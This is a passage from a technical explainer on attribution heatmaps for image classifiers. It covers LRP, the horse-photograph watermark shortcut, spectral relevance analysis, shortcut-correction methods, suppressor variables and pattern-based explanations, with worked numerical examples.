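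Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard, because masking a word may produce a sentence unlike anything in the training data. You et al. also measured only the change in the predicted logit, which can include evidence shared by both classes. In the two-logit example, leave-one-out for A gives 5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, the same as LRP. For A − B, it gives 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

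## Horse photographs, watermarks and the search for shortcuts

If the photographs of one class share an accidental mark, a classifier may learn the mark instead of the object. The mark is then a shortcut, because it predicts the class in the training data but not where the classifier is meant to be used. Researchers call reliance on a shortcut Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. High accuracy can't rule out shortcuts if the test photographs contain the same mark, so researchers have used heatmaps to search for them.

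The best-known discovery came in 2016, when Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues compared two classifiers in *Analyzing Classifiers*. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object.

### A source tag in the corner

One classifier was a deep network, first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to PASCAL VOC. The other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that works in four stages:

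1. It describes many small, overlapping patches of the photograph by the edges they contain.
2. It compares each description with 256 typical patterns learned from the training photographs, and records how well it matches each pattern and how it deviates from it.
3. It averages these records over the whole photograph and over several parts of it, such as the four quarters, and joins the averages into one long list of numbers.
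4. A separate linear score for each class turns the list into a yes/no answer, and a positive score means that the object is present.

Lapuschkin and colleagues extended LRP to this design. The linear score splits into terms as usual, and the epsilon rule divides each term among the patches. LRP then spreads each patch's relevance equally over its pixels, so the heatmaps are much coarser than the network's.

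The two classifiers seemed equally good at recognising horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with the object above those without it, was 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. Over all 20 classes the gap was far wider, with the Fisher-vector classifier at 60.0% and the network at 72.1%.

In the heatmaps for a photograph of a horse, the network's relevance was on the animal, while almost all of the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance was in the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a small copyright tag naming the source of the picture. Similar tags appear at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs, which came from the same online collection. PASCAL VOC had been a benchmark for years without anyone reporting the tags. The average heatmap over a sample of horse photographs was also bright in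 that corner.

A summary statistic would probably not have revealed the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues also divided the average relevance per pixel outside the box around the object by the average inside it. For the Fisher-vector classifier, this ratio was 1.08 for boats, which it recognised mainly by the water, but only 0.40 for horses, which is typical of the 20 classes. The tag covers few pixels and is missing from four fifths of the horse photographs, so it has little effect on an average.

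### Removing the tag and adding it to a car

The heatmaps showed that the tag contributed to the horse score, and counting the tags showed that it was informative about the class. Neither finding establishes that the tag decided the classification, because a photograph could contain enough other evidence of a horse to keep the score positive without the tag.

When the researchers edited the watermark out of a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's answer and heatmap stayed almost the same. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite test. The classifier correctly found no horse in an image of a sports car on a green meadow, but detected one after the researchers added the watermark.

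These edits show that the tag is a boundary cue between "horse" and "no horse" for this classifier, but not that it is one between "horse" and "car". Lapuschkin and colleagues say the classification changed from car to horse, but the classifier has a separate detector for each class, and their detailed account gives only the horse detector's output. The car detector may still have detected a car. The meadow may also have contributed, since horses often stand on grass, so the same tag might not be enough in a photograph of a car in a garage.

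A comparison over the test set suggests that the effect was widespread. The Fisher-vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network detected nearly equal shares of both. This is weaker evidence than the edits that the tag itself mattered, because photographs from one collection may resemble each other in other ways. But the two results are consistent, and together they make a strong case that the Fisher-vector classifier relied on the tag.

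The conditions also favoured LRP. The horse detector has a single score with its threshold at zero, so no other logit shares part of the evidence. The cue is present in the picture, unlike the gap in a handwritten 4, and it lies well away from the horse. The network also provided a rough control. Its heatmap for the same photograph didn't mark the tag, so a tag doesn't attract relevance in every classifier just because it stands out. The control is rough because the network's heatmaps used a different propagation rule, alpha-beta with α = 2 and β = 1.

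### Spectral relevance analysis

A person had to look at heatmaps one by one to find the tag, which is impractical for thousands of photographs. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups so that a person has to inspect only a few from each.

The method first computes a heatmap for every photograph of the class and shrinks it, in their experiments to a grid of 20 by 20. It then links each heatmap to those most similar to it. A matrix W records the links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, D, has the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal. The difference

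L = D − W

is the graph Laplacian, and its eigenvalues, a set of numbers computed from the matrix, reveal how many groups there are. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

Suppose only two links connect four heatmaps, one joining the first to the second and the other joining the third to the fourth. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two pairs. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now zero, but the jump after the second eigenvalue still indicates two groups. SpRAy identifies such jumps, known as eigengaps, and a standard clustering method then assigns each heatmap to a group.

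For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the source tag in upright photographs
- detecting the source tag in wide photographs
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping.

The same analysis found only one main group of horses when applied to the photographs themselves or to the network's heatmaps. The grouping therefore came from how the Fisher-vector classifier responded to the photographs, not from their appearance.

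Two of the four strategies use the same tag. SpRAy compares where the relevance lies, so the same cue can form two groups when the photograph's format changes the cue's place or shape on the grid. For the same reason, a shortcut that appears in a different place in every photograph may not form a group. A person also has to look at each group and decide what its heatmaps have in common.

Both classifiers found horses more often in photographs with hurdles, but this alone doesn't show that either relied on the hurdles. The horse in such photographs is often jumping towards the camera, so it looks tall and narrow, which could also explain the difference. The Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps marked the hurdles, while the network's marked the horse and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network didn't use the hurdles. This conclusion rests on the heatmaps and, unlike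 the one about the tag, wasn't tested with edited photographs.

### Aeroplanes and padded borders

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the network, which had looked like the more sensible of the two classifiers. One group of aeroplane heatmaps had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this pattern when they earlier inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye.

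The edges came from how the researchers prepared the images. The network accepts only square images, so they shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels and filled the rest of the square by repeating the outermost pixels. When a photograph shows an aeroplane flying in a clear sky, this adds smooth blue strips at the top and bottom of the image.

They tested the suspicion by preparing the same photographs in other ways: cropping them to a square, mirroring their content at the edges, or filling the area with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score on aeroplane photographs. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did.

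In photographs without aeroplanes, smooth strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, whereas noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. These results are more convincing than the effect of noise alone, because any network may react badly to strips of random dots. The effect was also larger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides, as one would expect if the network had learned the strips from photographs of the sky.

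These experiments show that the padding affected the score. They don't establish that it was a boundary cue, one that decides between classes, because Lapuschkin and colleagues report average changes in the score and not how many answers changed. They also say that the network didn't depend mainly on the border to recognise aeroplanes. The horse tag, by contrast, changed at least some of the network's decisions.

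### A controlled test with cats and dogs

In both cases the researchers saw a suspicious feature in a heatmap and then confirmed that the classifier used it as a shortcut. Neither case shows how often a heatmap would highlight an equally suspicious feature that the classifier doesn't use this way. Measuring that requires classifiers for which the feature's role is known in advance.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, built such classifiers. They prepared three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the predictive version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark at the top. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so the watermark gave no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, one for each combination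 of five random divisions of the data and five random starting points, and tested them on all three versions.

They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher dog score than a randomly chosen cat. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Watermark in training | Tested with predictive watermark | Tested with balanced watermark | Tested without watermark |
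|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row learned the shortcut. They scored highest when the watermark predicted the animal, but their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer did. The networks with balanced training scored about the same on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with five attribution methods. Two of these were LRP with the epsilon rule and LRP with the alpha-beta rule. For each heatmap they calculated

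RIW = average relevance per watermark pixel / average relevance per pixel in the whole image

after replacing every relevance by its absolute value. RIW stands for "relative importance on watermark", and a value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels have twice the average relevance. On the copies without a watermark, they measured the same area of the photograph.

If heatmaps mainly reflect shortcuts, the ratio should be much higher after predictive training than after balanced training. If they mainly reflect what stands out in the picture, the ratio should depend on whether the watermark is present, regardless of the training. The next table gives the ratio for the two LRP rules, averaged over cats and dogs. The short table after it gives the same ratio for an edge-detection filter and for the photograph's pixel values treated as relevances, neither of which needs a network.

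| Watermark in training | Epsilon, watermark present | Epsilon, watermark absent | Alpha-beta, watermark present | Alpha-beta, watermark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Balanced | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| None | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

| Comparison without a network | Watermark present | Watermark absent |
|---|---|---|
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Pixel values | 1.4 | 1.0 |

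The watermark received roughly twice the average relevance in every training setting, including the one where the networks never saw it. Across the five methods, the watermark's presence in the test photograph explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in this ratio, while whether it had been predictive or balanced in training explained at most 3%. The results were similar whether the watermark's position was fixed or random.

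Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution methods respond mainly to bright or sharply outlined structures in the image, not to what the network has learned. They suggest that earlier successes, including finding the tag in the horse photographs, may have been partly luck, because the informative feature also stood out.

### How far the result reaches

The comparison with the balanced networks best supports Clark and colleagues. If the watermark had pushed these networks towards "dog", they would have done better on test photographs where dogs usually have it, and if towards "cat", worse. Their AUROC was 0.89 either way. Yet a heatmap gave the watermark 1.7 times the average relevance, so someone who looked at it could easily have reported a shortcut that wasn't there.

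The networks trained without watermarks are a less clear case. Their AUROC was 0.898 on clean photographs, 0.871 when half of each class had the watermark, and 0.847 when it was mostly on dogs. The watermark therefore affected their output, and the larger fall in the last case suggests that it pushed them towards "cat" on average. High relevance on the watermark may then describe these networks correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they had learned the watermark in training.

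Their ratios are also evidence against the view that the heatmaps are largely independent of the network. Under the alpha-beta rule, the watermark had a ratio of 3.0 in these networks and 1.7 in the balanced ones. The test photographs were the same, so the difference must come from the networks. A plausible reason is that networks learn to respond less to a useless watermark when it appears often in training. Clark and colleagues accept that informativeness and novelty may both contribute, but call salience the dominant factor.

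Clark and colleagues calculated the 3% figure over all the test photographs, half of which had no watermark. The role of the watermark in training makes little difference to the heatmaps of that half. The wide gap between the two halves also increases the total variance, so every other influence explains a smaller share of it. For the watermarked photographs alone, a rough estimate from the published means and standard errors is that the difference between predictive and balanced training explains about 15% of the variance for the epsilon rule and 19% for the alpha-beta rule. The same arithmetic applied to all the photographs reproduces the published 3%.

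So the heatmaps did contain some information about the shortcut, and in the right direction. But this information is of little use to someone with only one classifier. They could not interpret the difference between a ratio of 1.9 and one of 1.7 without heatmaps of the same photographs from a network known not to use the watermark.

#### Absolute values

The ratio also leaves out the sign of the relevance, which shows which class a feature favours. Clark and colleagues wanted a measure of general importance that wasn't aimed at a particular class. Suppose the watermark has two pixels. If both have a relevance of +3 for "dog", the watermark raises the dog score by 6. If one has +3 and the other −3, it adds nothing, yet the average absolute relevance is 3 in both cases. The balanced networks may well resemble the second case, since the watermark didn't favour either animal. Adding up the signed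 relevances over the watermark would show whether they do.

An example from Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, shows what the sign of the relevance can add. They trained a network to distinguish smiling from unsmiling faces in photographs with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. In LRP heatmaps, a bold watermark was strong positive evidence for "smiling". On one unsmiling face, the mouth had positive relevance for "not smiling" and the bold watermark had negative relevance. Absolute values would show that both were important, but not that they had opposite effects. These are selected examples without a balanced network for comparison, so they don't settle whether signed heatmaps would pass the test that Clark and colleagues set.

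#### The choice of score

The choice of which score to propagate is a less likely explanation here than for dog breeds among 1,000 ImageNet classes. With only two classes, the usual training loss changes the two sets of last-layer weights by equal and opposite amounts, so any part they share comes from the random starting weights. Propagating the difference between the logits would still be a simple check.

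#### Comparison with the horse tag

Clark and colleagues used standard settings, partly to match the earlier work. But their settings for the alpha-beta rule are the ones Lapuschkin and colleagues applied to the deep network, which ignored the horse tag. The heatmaps that revealed the tag came from a Fisher-vector classifier and the epsilon rule. The 2026 experiments test whether LRP can diagnose shortcuts in convolutional networks, but they don't repeat the original case or cover the composite rules that researchers now recommend for such networks.

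Binder and colleagues' reply to the randomisation tests applies here too, at least in part. The three kinds of training use the same photographs of cats and dogs, so the resulting networks have much in common, and even faithful heatmaps should be partly alike. But this doesn't explain why a watermark that no longer favours either class keeps almost all of its relevance.

The main fault in this experiment is therefore the inference that the network uses the watermark as a shortcut because the watermark has high relevance. High relevance is compatible with a shortcut, but also with a reaction to something unfamiliar or with positive and negative contributions that cancel. The watermark could also be a suppressor variable, which carries no class information itself but helps the network remove noise. Here, the network might use the watermark's pixels to correct for the brightness the watermark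 adds to the animal underneath.

### Inverted colours and changed lightness

The watermark brightens the photograph, and bright pixels usually have high values. To separate the effect of these high values from that of sharp edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted values, so that 0 was the brightest and 1 the darkest. The pictures looked the same, and the edges were just as strong. The new networks relied on the watermark as much as the old ones had. After predictive training, their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.78 when the watermark became balanced.

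The epsilon rule gave the opposite result. The watermark area had less relevance with the watermark than without it, even in networks that demonstrably used the watermark to tell cats from dogs. A reader of these heatmaps would probably have missed the shortcut.

The pixel values may explain this. The watermark has grey values from 0.2 to 0.4, and in the inverted coding it multiplies each pixel beneath it by the grey value at that point. A medium grey pixel of 0.5 drops to between 0.1 and 0.2. In the normal coding, the same pixel rises to between 0.8 and 0.9. Because the epsilon rule multiplies a pixel's value by a gradient, the relevance tends to fall or rise with the value, as it did when researchers recoded the handwritten digits. The networks were trained separately on each coding, so their gradients may differ too, but the relevance changes in the direction the formula predicts.

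This reversal didn't occur under the alpha-beta rule, where the watermark still raised the relevance of its area. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that the rule responds more to edges than to brightness. They report the increase for all three kinds of training in their results section, but in the discussion they mention it only for the predictive networks and those trained without watermarks. Either way, two forms of LRP gave opposite impressions of a shortcut that the network was using.

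In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the whole image instead of one area. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored each as three channels, for hue, lightness and saturation. In the predictive version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened a quarter. Networks learned this shortcut even more readily than the watermark. Those that learned it had an AUROC of 0.97 when lightness predicted the class and 0.64 when it did not.

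In the predictive version, darkness indicates an animal as reliably as brightness indicates a vehicle. If relevance followed the information in the lightness channel, the channel should receive similar relevance in dark and bright pictures. Under both LRP rules, brightening a picture raised the channel's share of the relevance and darkening it lowered that share, whichever way the researchers had trained the network. The gap between dark and bright pictures was wider after predictive training, especially under the alpha-beta rule, so the learned shortcut did affect the relevance. But in a dark picture of an animal, the heatmap would still understate the importance of lightness, the feature that made the picture easy to classify.

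In the lightness study and the inverted watermark study, the epsilon rule fails because of how it uses pixel values, before any reader interprets the heatmap. An easy check for this problem is to reverse the pixel scale and compare the results. This doesn't require a new network if the first layer is adjusted to compensate, as in the earlier experiments with digits.

### From finding shortcuts to correcting them

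A false alarm matters most when someone acts on it. A balanced network might use the watermark's pixels only to better detect the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues warn that forcing the network to ignore those pixels could make it less accurate for no benefit.

SpRAy is exposed to the same risk because it works on heatmaps. Clark and colleagues looked for the pattern that accounted for most of the variation among the heatmaps of watermarked photographs. The watermark was clearly visible in this pattern after every kind of training. They didn't run SpRAy, but the result suggests that SpRAy could separate photographs by a conspicuous mark even if the mark doesn't affect the choice of class. A group of similar heatmaps is therefore a reason to edit some of the photographs and see whether the answers change.

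Delzer and Bender compared five methods of correcting a classifier once it has been found to rely on a shortcut. They tested the methods under conditions meant to resemble medical imaging: few training images, a very strong link between the shortcut and the class, and the same link in the validation data used to choose settings. Most of the methods need group labels, which record each image's class and whether it contains the shortcut. Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels obtained through SpRAy.

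The five methods intervene at different points:

- Group DRO trains the classifier to do better on whichever group it currently handles worst.
- Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- P-ClArC removes the direction that represents the shortcut from the network's internal values.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.
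- Counterfactual knowledge distillation creates altered images that change the classifier's answer and uses them to extend the training data.

P-ClArC is the easiest to follow with numbers. It first finds a direction v, of length 1, along which images with the shortcut differ from images of the same class without it. It then replaces the internal values x of every image by

x − v(v · x) + v(v · z)

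where z is the average for images without the shortcut. If v is (0, 1), x is (3, 5) and z is (1, 0.5), the result is (3, 0.5). The first value stays the same, and the second becomes that of a typical image without the watermark. This works well only if the useful features don't lie along the same direction. The method also changes every image in the same way, so it can do harm when a feature is a shortcut for one class but a legitimate sign of another.

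Delzer and Bender found that explanation-based methods generally did better than the others, and that counterfactual knowledge distillation improved performance beyond the biased data most consistently. It is also the only one of the five methods that doesn't need group labels. These results are some evidence that explanations can help repair a classifier, but they don't show that a heatmap alone can identify the shortcut, since the most consistent method relies on images altered to change the classifier's answer.

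SpRAy was a less dependable source of labels because it worked poorly with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. In an easy example, where half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white, the heatmaps of the zeros formed two clear groups, one for colour and one for shape. Shortcuts without a fixed place or outline are harder to separate. For these, Delzer and Bender suggest grouping relevances from a deeper layer, where two features that overlap in the picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast, may activate different neurons.

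Small groups also make it hard to check whether a correction has worked. If nearly every dog in the data has a watermark, few photographs of dogs without one are left for testing. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made the choice of method and settings unreliable. Editing photographs can supply some of the missing combinations, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues added the tag from horse photographs to a picture of a car.

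## A two-variable classifier that needs an uninformative feature

The watermark on the cat and dog photographs may have acted as a suppressor variable, but a trained network has too many weights for anyone to check this by hand. The two-input classifier below is small enough to work out completely. Its class boundary depends about equally on both inputs, although only one of them is related to the class.

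### Cancelling noise with another measurement

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the simplest version. One sensor records a brain signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the brain signal, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1, which are equal in size even though the second sensor records no brain signal.

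Real disturbances rarely match so exactly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, therefore allow the noise in the two inputs to be merely correlated (XAI stands for explainable AI). The class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

x₁ = z + η₁

x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ follow a normal distribution with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. The class doesn't affect x₂, so someone who knew only x₂ could do no better than guess.

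To find the best weights, fix the weight of x₁ at 1 and subtract k times x₂. The score is then

f = x₁ − kx₂ = z + (η₁ − kη₂)

The class enters this score with the same strength whatever k is, so the best k is the one that leaves the least noise. The variance of the noise is

s₁² − 2k · c · s₁s₂ + k²s₂²

which is smallest at k = c · s₁/s₂. The optimal weights are therefore proportional to (1, −c · s₁/s₂). Wilming and colleagues derive the same weights from the full probability distributions, which shows that no other classifier, linear or not, makes fewer errors on such data.

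If η₁ and η₂ have variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in their illustrations, and a correlation of 0.8, then k = 0.8 · 0.894/0.707 ≈ 1.01 and the weights are (1, −1.01). Subtracting 1.01x₂ from x₁ reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises accuracy from 87% to 97%.

The input x₂ helps only in combination with x₁. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ is unknown, class +1 is 92% probable. If x₂ is also 1, the probability drops to 48%, because noise alone would produce an x₁ of about 1 on average. So x₂ is a boundary cue but not an informative feature. With x₁ at 1, changing x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the score from 1 to −1.02 and switches the prediction to class −1.

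The size of a weight doesn't show whether an input is informative. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise has a variance of 1.02 in x₁ and 0.15 in x₂, with a covariance of −0.30. Since k is also the covariance divided by the variance of η₂, it equals −2. The optimal weights are (1, 2), so the uninformative input x₂ has twice the weight of the informative input x₁.

### What LRP returns

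Multiplying each weight by its input gives these relevances for four inputs that the classifier with weights (1, −1.01) assigns to class +1:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Score | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.99 | 1.5 | −0.51 |
| (0.6, −0.6) | 1.21 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| (−0.1, −1) | 0.91 | −0.1 | 1.01 |

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, write that LRP reduces to the weight vector in a linear model. That is true of the gradient but not of LRP. The weight of x₂ is always −1.01, while its relevance in the table ranges from −0.51 to 1.01.

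Because x₂ averages zero in both classes, its relevance does too, while x₁ has an average relevance of 1 over inputs from class +1. Averaging many signed heatmaps from that class would therefore give (1, 0), in which only the informative input has nonzero relevance. But this result depends on the zero point of the scale, as it did for blank paper in the digit images. If the instrument added 3 to every reading of x₂ and a bias compensated for it, x₂ would have an average relevance of −3.04. Taking absolute values before averaging also gives the uninformative input a third of the total relevance, with averages of 1.12 for x₁ and 0.57 for x₂.

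In the last row of the table, x₂ receives more than the whole score. This is a fair account of the decision, because x₁ alone was slightly negative and would have led to class −1.

A reader would be wrong to conclude from the relevance of x₂ that x₂ differs between the classes, but neither the propagation rule nor the choice of score causes this mistake. At (0.6, −0.6) both contributions are positive, so the z-plus rule gives the same result as the z rule. Explaining the difference between two logits helped in earlier examples, but it would change nothing here because the score is already zero at the class boundary and contains nothing that the classes share.

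Methods that alter the input also assign importance to x₂. With the numbers above, removing x₁ increases the mean squared error by 1.02 and removing x₂ increases it by 0.25, according to Wilming and colleagues' formulas for a simple form of pixel flipping. A counterfactual would change both inputs by almost the same amount, since the boundary point nearest to (1, 0) is about (0.51, 0.50).

### Weights and patterns

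In 2013, Haufe and colleagues explained the problem by distinguishing backward models from forward models. A classifier is a backward model, which computes the class from the measurements. Its weights act as a filter that extracts the signal and cancels the noise. A forward model describes how the class gives rise to the measurements. Here the forward model is x = az + η with a = (1, 0). The vector a is the activation pattern, which measures how strongly the signal is present in each input.

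For a linear model with one output, the pattern follows from the weights and the data:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f) / Var(f)

In the example, Var(f) is 1.288, of which 1 comes from the class and 0.288 from the remaining noise. The covariance of x₁ with f is also 1.288. For x₂ it is 0.506 − 1.012 · 0.5 = 0, where 0.506 is the covariance of x₂ with x₁. The pattern is therefore (1, 0). The classifier uses x₂ to compute its output, but across the data the output is statistically independent of x₂ because the subtraction removes exactly the part of x₁ that varied with x₂.

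Haufe and colleagues contrast two uses of brain recordings. A surgeon who must avoid damaging a brain function needs to know where the signal originates, and large weights could point to the wrong tissue. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs only to extract the signal accurately, and the weights are right for that. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the conversion to magnetic recordings of brain activity, on the grounds that raw weights partly serve to cancel correlated noise.

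Patterns have the opposite weakness, because they can mark features that the classifier ignores. Suppose a linear classifier distinguishes the two species of gull by the harbour wall alone, and most birds in front of a wall have yellow legs. Leg colour then varies with the classifier's output and gets a non-zero pattern value, even though its weight is zero and changing it would not affect the output.

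### PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (*Learning how to explain neural networks*, 2018) extended the idea to deep networks. They argue that an explanation method should work on linear models, the simplest networks, before anyone trusts it on networks with millions of parameters, and that LRP fails this test.

Their method PatternAttribution computes a pattern for every neuron from the training data. As *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes, it then uses deep Taylor decomposition and looks for each neuron's root point in the direction of its pattern. The pattern a replaces the direction v in the formula given earlier, so the share of input i is proportional to wᵢaᵢ.

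In a linear classifier, an input now receives relevance only if its weight and its pattern value are both non-zero. The suppressor x₂ has a pattern value of zero and the gull's legs have a weight of zero, so neither receives any.

This can mislead readers about individual decisions. At (−0.1, −1), PatternAttribution assigns the whole score of 0.91 to x₁. A reader would conclude that the value of x₁ favoured class +1, when it slightly favoured class −1 and the correction by x₂ led the classifier to choose +1.

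### Artificial images with suppressor pixels

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, turned the two-variable example into images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left, even though the upper right corner by itself held no information about the class.

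They trained linear classifiers on 100 such data sets and computed LRP heatmaps with the z rule and with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1). Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LRP gave the upper right corner about as much relevance as the upper left, and gave much less to the lower left, where the signal is free of the distractor. PatternAttribution and the related method PatternNet, which propagates patterns instead of weights, came closest to marking only the signal.

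These average heatmaps use absolute values, so the distractor's positive and negative relevances don't cancel. This can't fully explain why LRP marked the right-hand side, because it also did so in the single example that Wilming and colleagues show. In the same example, the heatmaps from the two pattern methods closely matched their averages over all images and barely resembled the image they were meant to explain. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to the strong influence of the training data as a whole.

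Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, made the task harder. Their images measure 64 by 64 pixels and contain shapes made of four blocks, in the form of a T or an L. There are four classification tasks:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it.
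- In the rigid task, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether both have the same sign.

The background is white noise, smoothed noise or an ImageNet photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a classifier can estimate the background beneath a shape from the pixels next to it and subtract that estimate. The neighbouring pixels then act as suppressors. The accuracies suggest that this helps a great deal. The linear classifier reached 90% on white noise with a signal weight of 0.03, and 100% on smoothed noise with a signal weight of only 0.02.

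Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods, including LRP, on a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. One score is the share of total absolute relevance that falls on the shapes' pixels, and another is how far the relevance would have to move to end up there. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the positions of both shapes count as correct, because a missing T is as informative as an L.

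They present LRP's scores in box plots and discuss the methods mostly as a group, because the methods usually scored similarly within a setting. Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. In the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, a simple edge filter that does not use the classifier beat nearly all the methods. No method was best in every setting.

Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors, which is plausible, but the strength of the shapes also changed. They adjusted it so that the classifiers could learn each task, and in the rigid task the signal weight was 0.575 on white noise but 0.375 on smoothed noise. Fainter shapes may receive less relevance regardless of how the classifier uses the background.

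PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but poorly when the shapes moved around. This makes sense because the method computes one fixed pattern per neuron from the whole training set, where the shapes appear in different places.

### Patterns near one image

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, address this weakness with a method named PatternLocal, which computes a separate pattern for each image. It has two steps:

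1. Approximate the network near the image by a linear model with weights w. One way is LIME, an attribution method that fits such a model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the image.
2. Compute the output ỹ of this linear model for the training images, give more weight to images that resemble the one being explained, and calculate a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ).

The constant λ keeps the result stable when few training images are similar. Gjølbye and colleagues use the linear model's output instead of the true labels because an explanation based on the labels would describe the task, regardless of what the network had learned.

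Their example has two independent signals s₁ and s₂ and a disturbance d. The inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, its local weights are (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ looks as important as x₁. The covariance of x₃ with the local output is the variance of d times (1 − 2 + 1), which is zero, so PatternLocal assigns x₃ zero importance.

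This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, although the method is meant to use those of the neighbourhood. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the inputs are almost uncorrelated, and the pattern becomes proportional to the weights again. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to show how the noise is correlated but narrow enough for a linear model to describe the network.

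On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in the XOR and rigid tasks, but edge filters matched or beat it with moving shapes on smoothed noise. The comparison did not include LRP. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings on images for which they knew the correct answer. That keeps the comparison fair, but someone explaining a real classifier has no such answers. They add that PatternLocal needs representative training data and works best when the images line up with one another, as medical scans often do.

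### Two standards for a correct explanation

In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues require every feature that a method marks as important to be statistically associated with the target, which here is the class. They call this the statistical association property. LRP lacks it, as do the gradient, integrated gradients and counterfactuals.

They defend the requirement by pointing to how people use explanations. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model corrects for age, so an attribution method marks age as important. A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease may then reject a sound model, and a researcher who doesn't know may report age as a risk factor. Haufe and colleagues argue that checking models against expert knowledge, making discoveries and finding targets for treatment all rely on important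 features being associated with the outcome, which these methods don't guarantee.

The competing standard is that an explanation should show what the model responds to. One formal version is the sensitivity axiom from the work on integrated gradients. If two inputs differ in one feature and the model gives them different predictions, that feature must receive non-zero importance. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 2) differ only in x₂, and the classifier puts them in different classes. The axiom therefore requires non-zero importance for x₂, while the statistical association property requires zero, so no attribution method can satisfy both.

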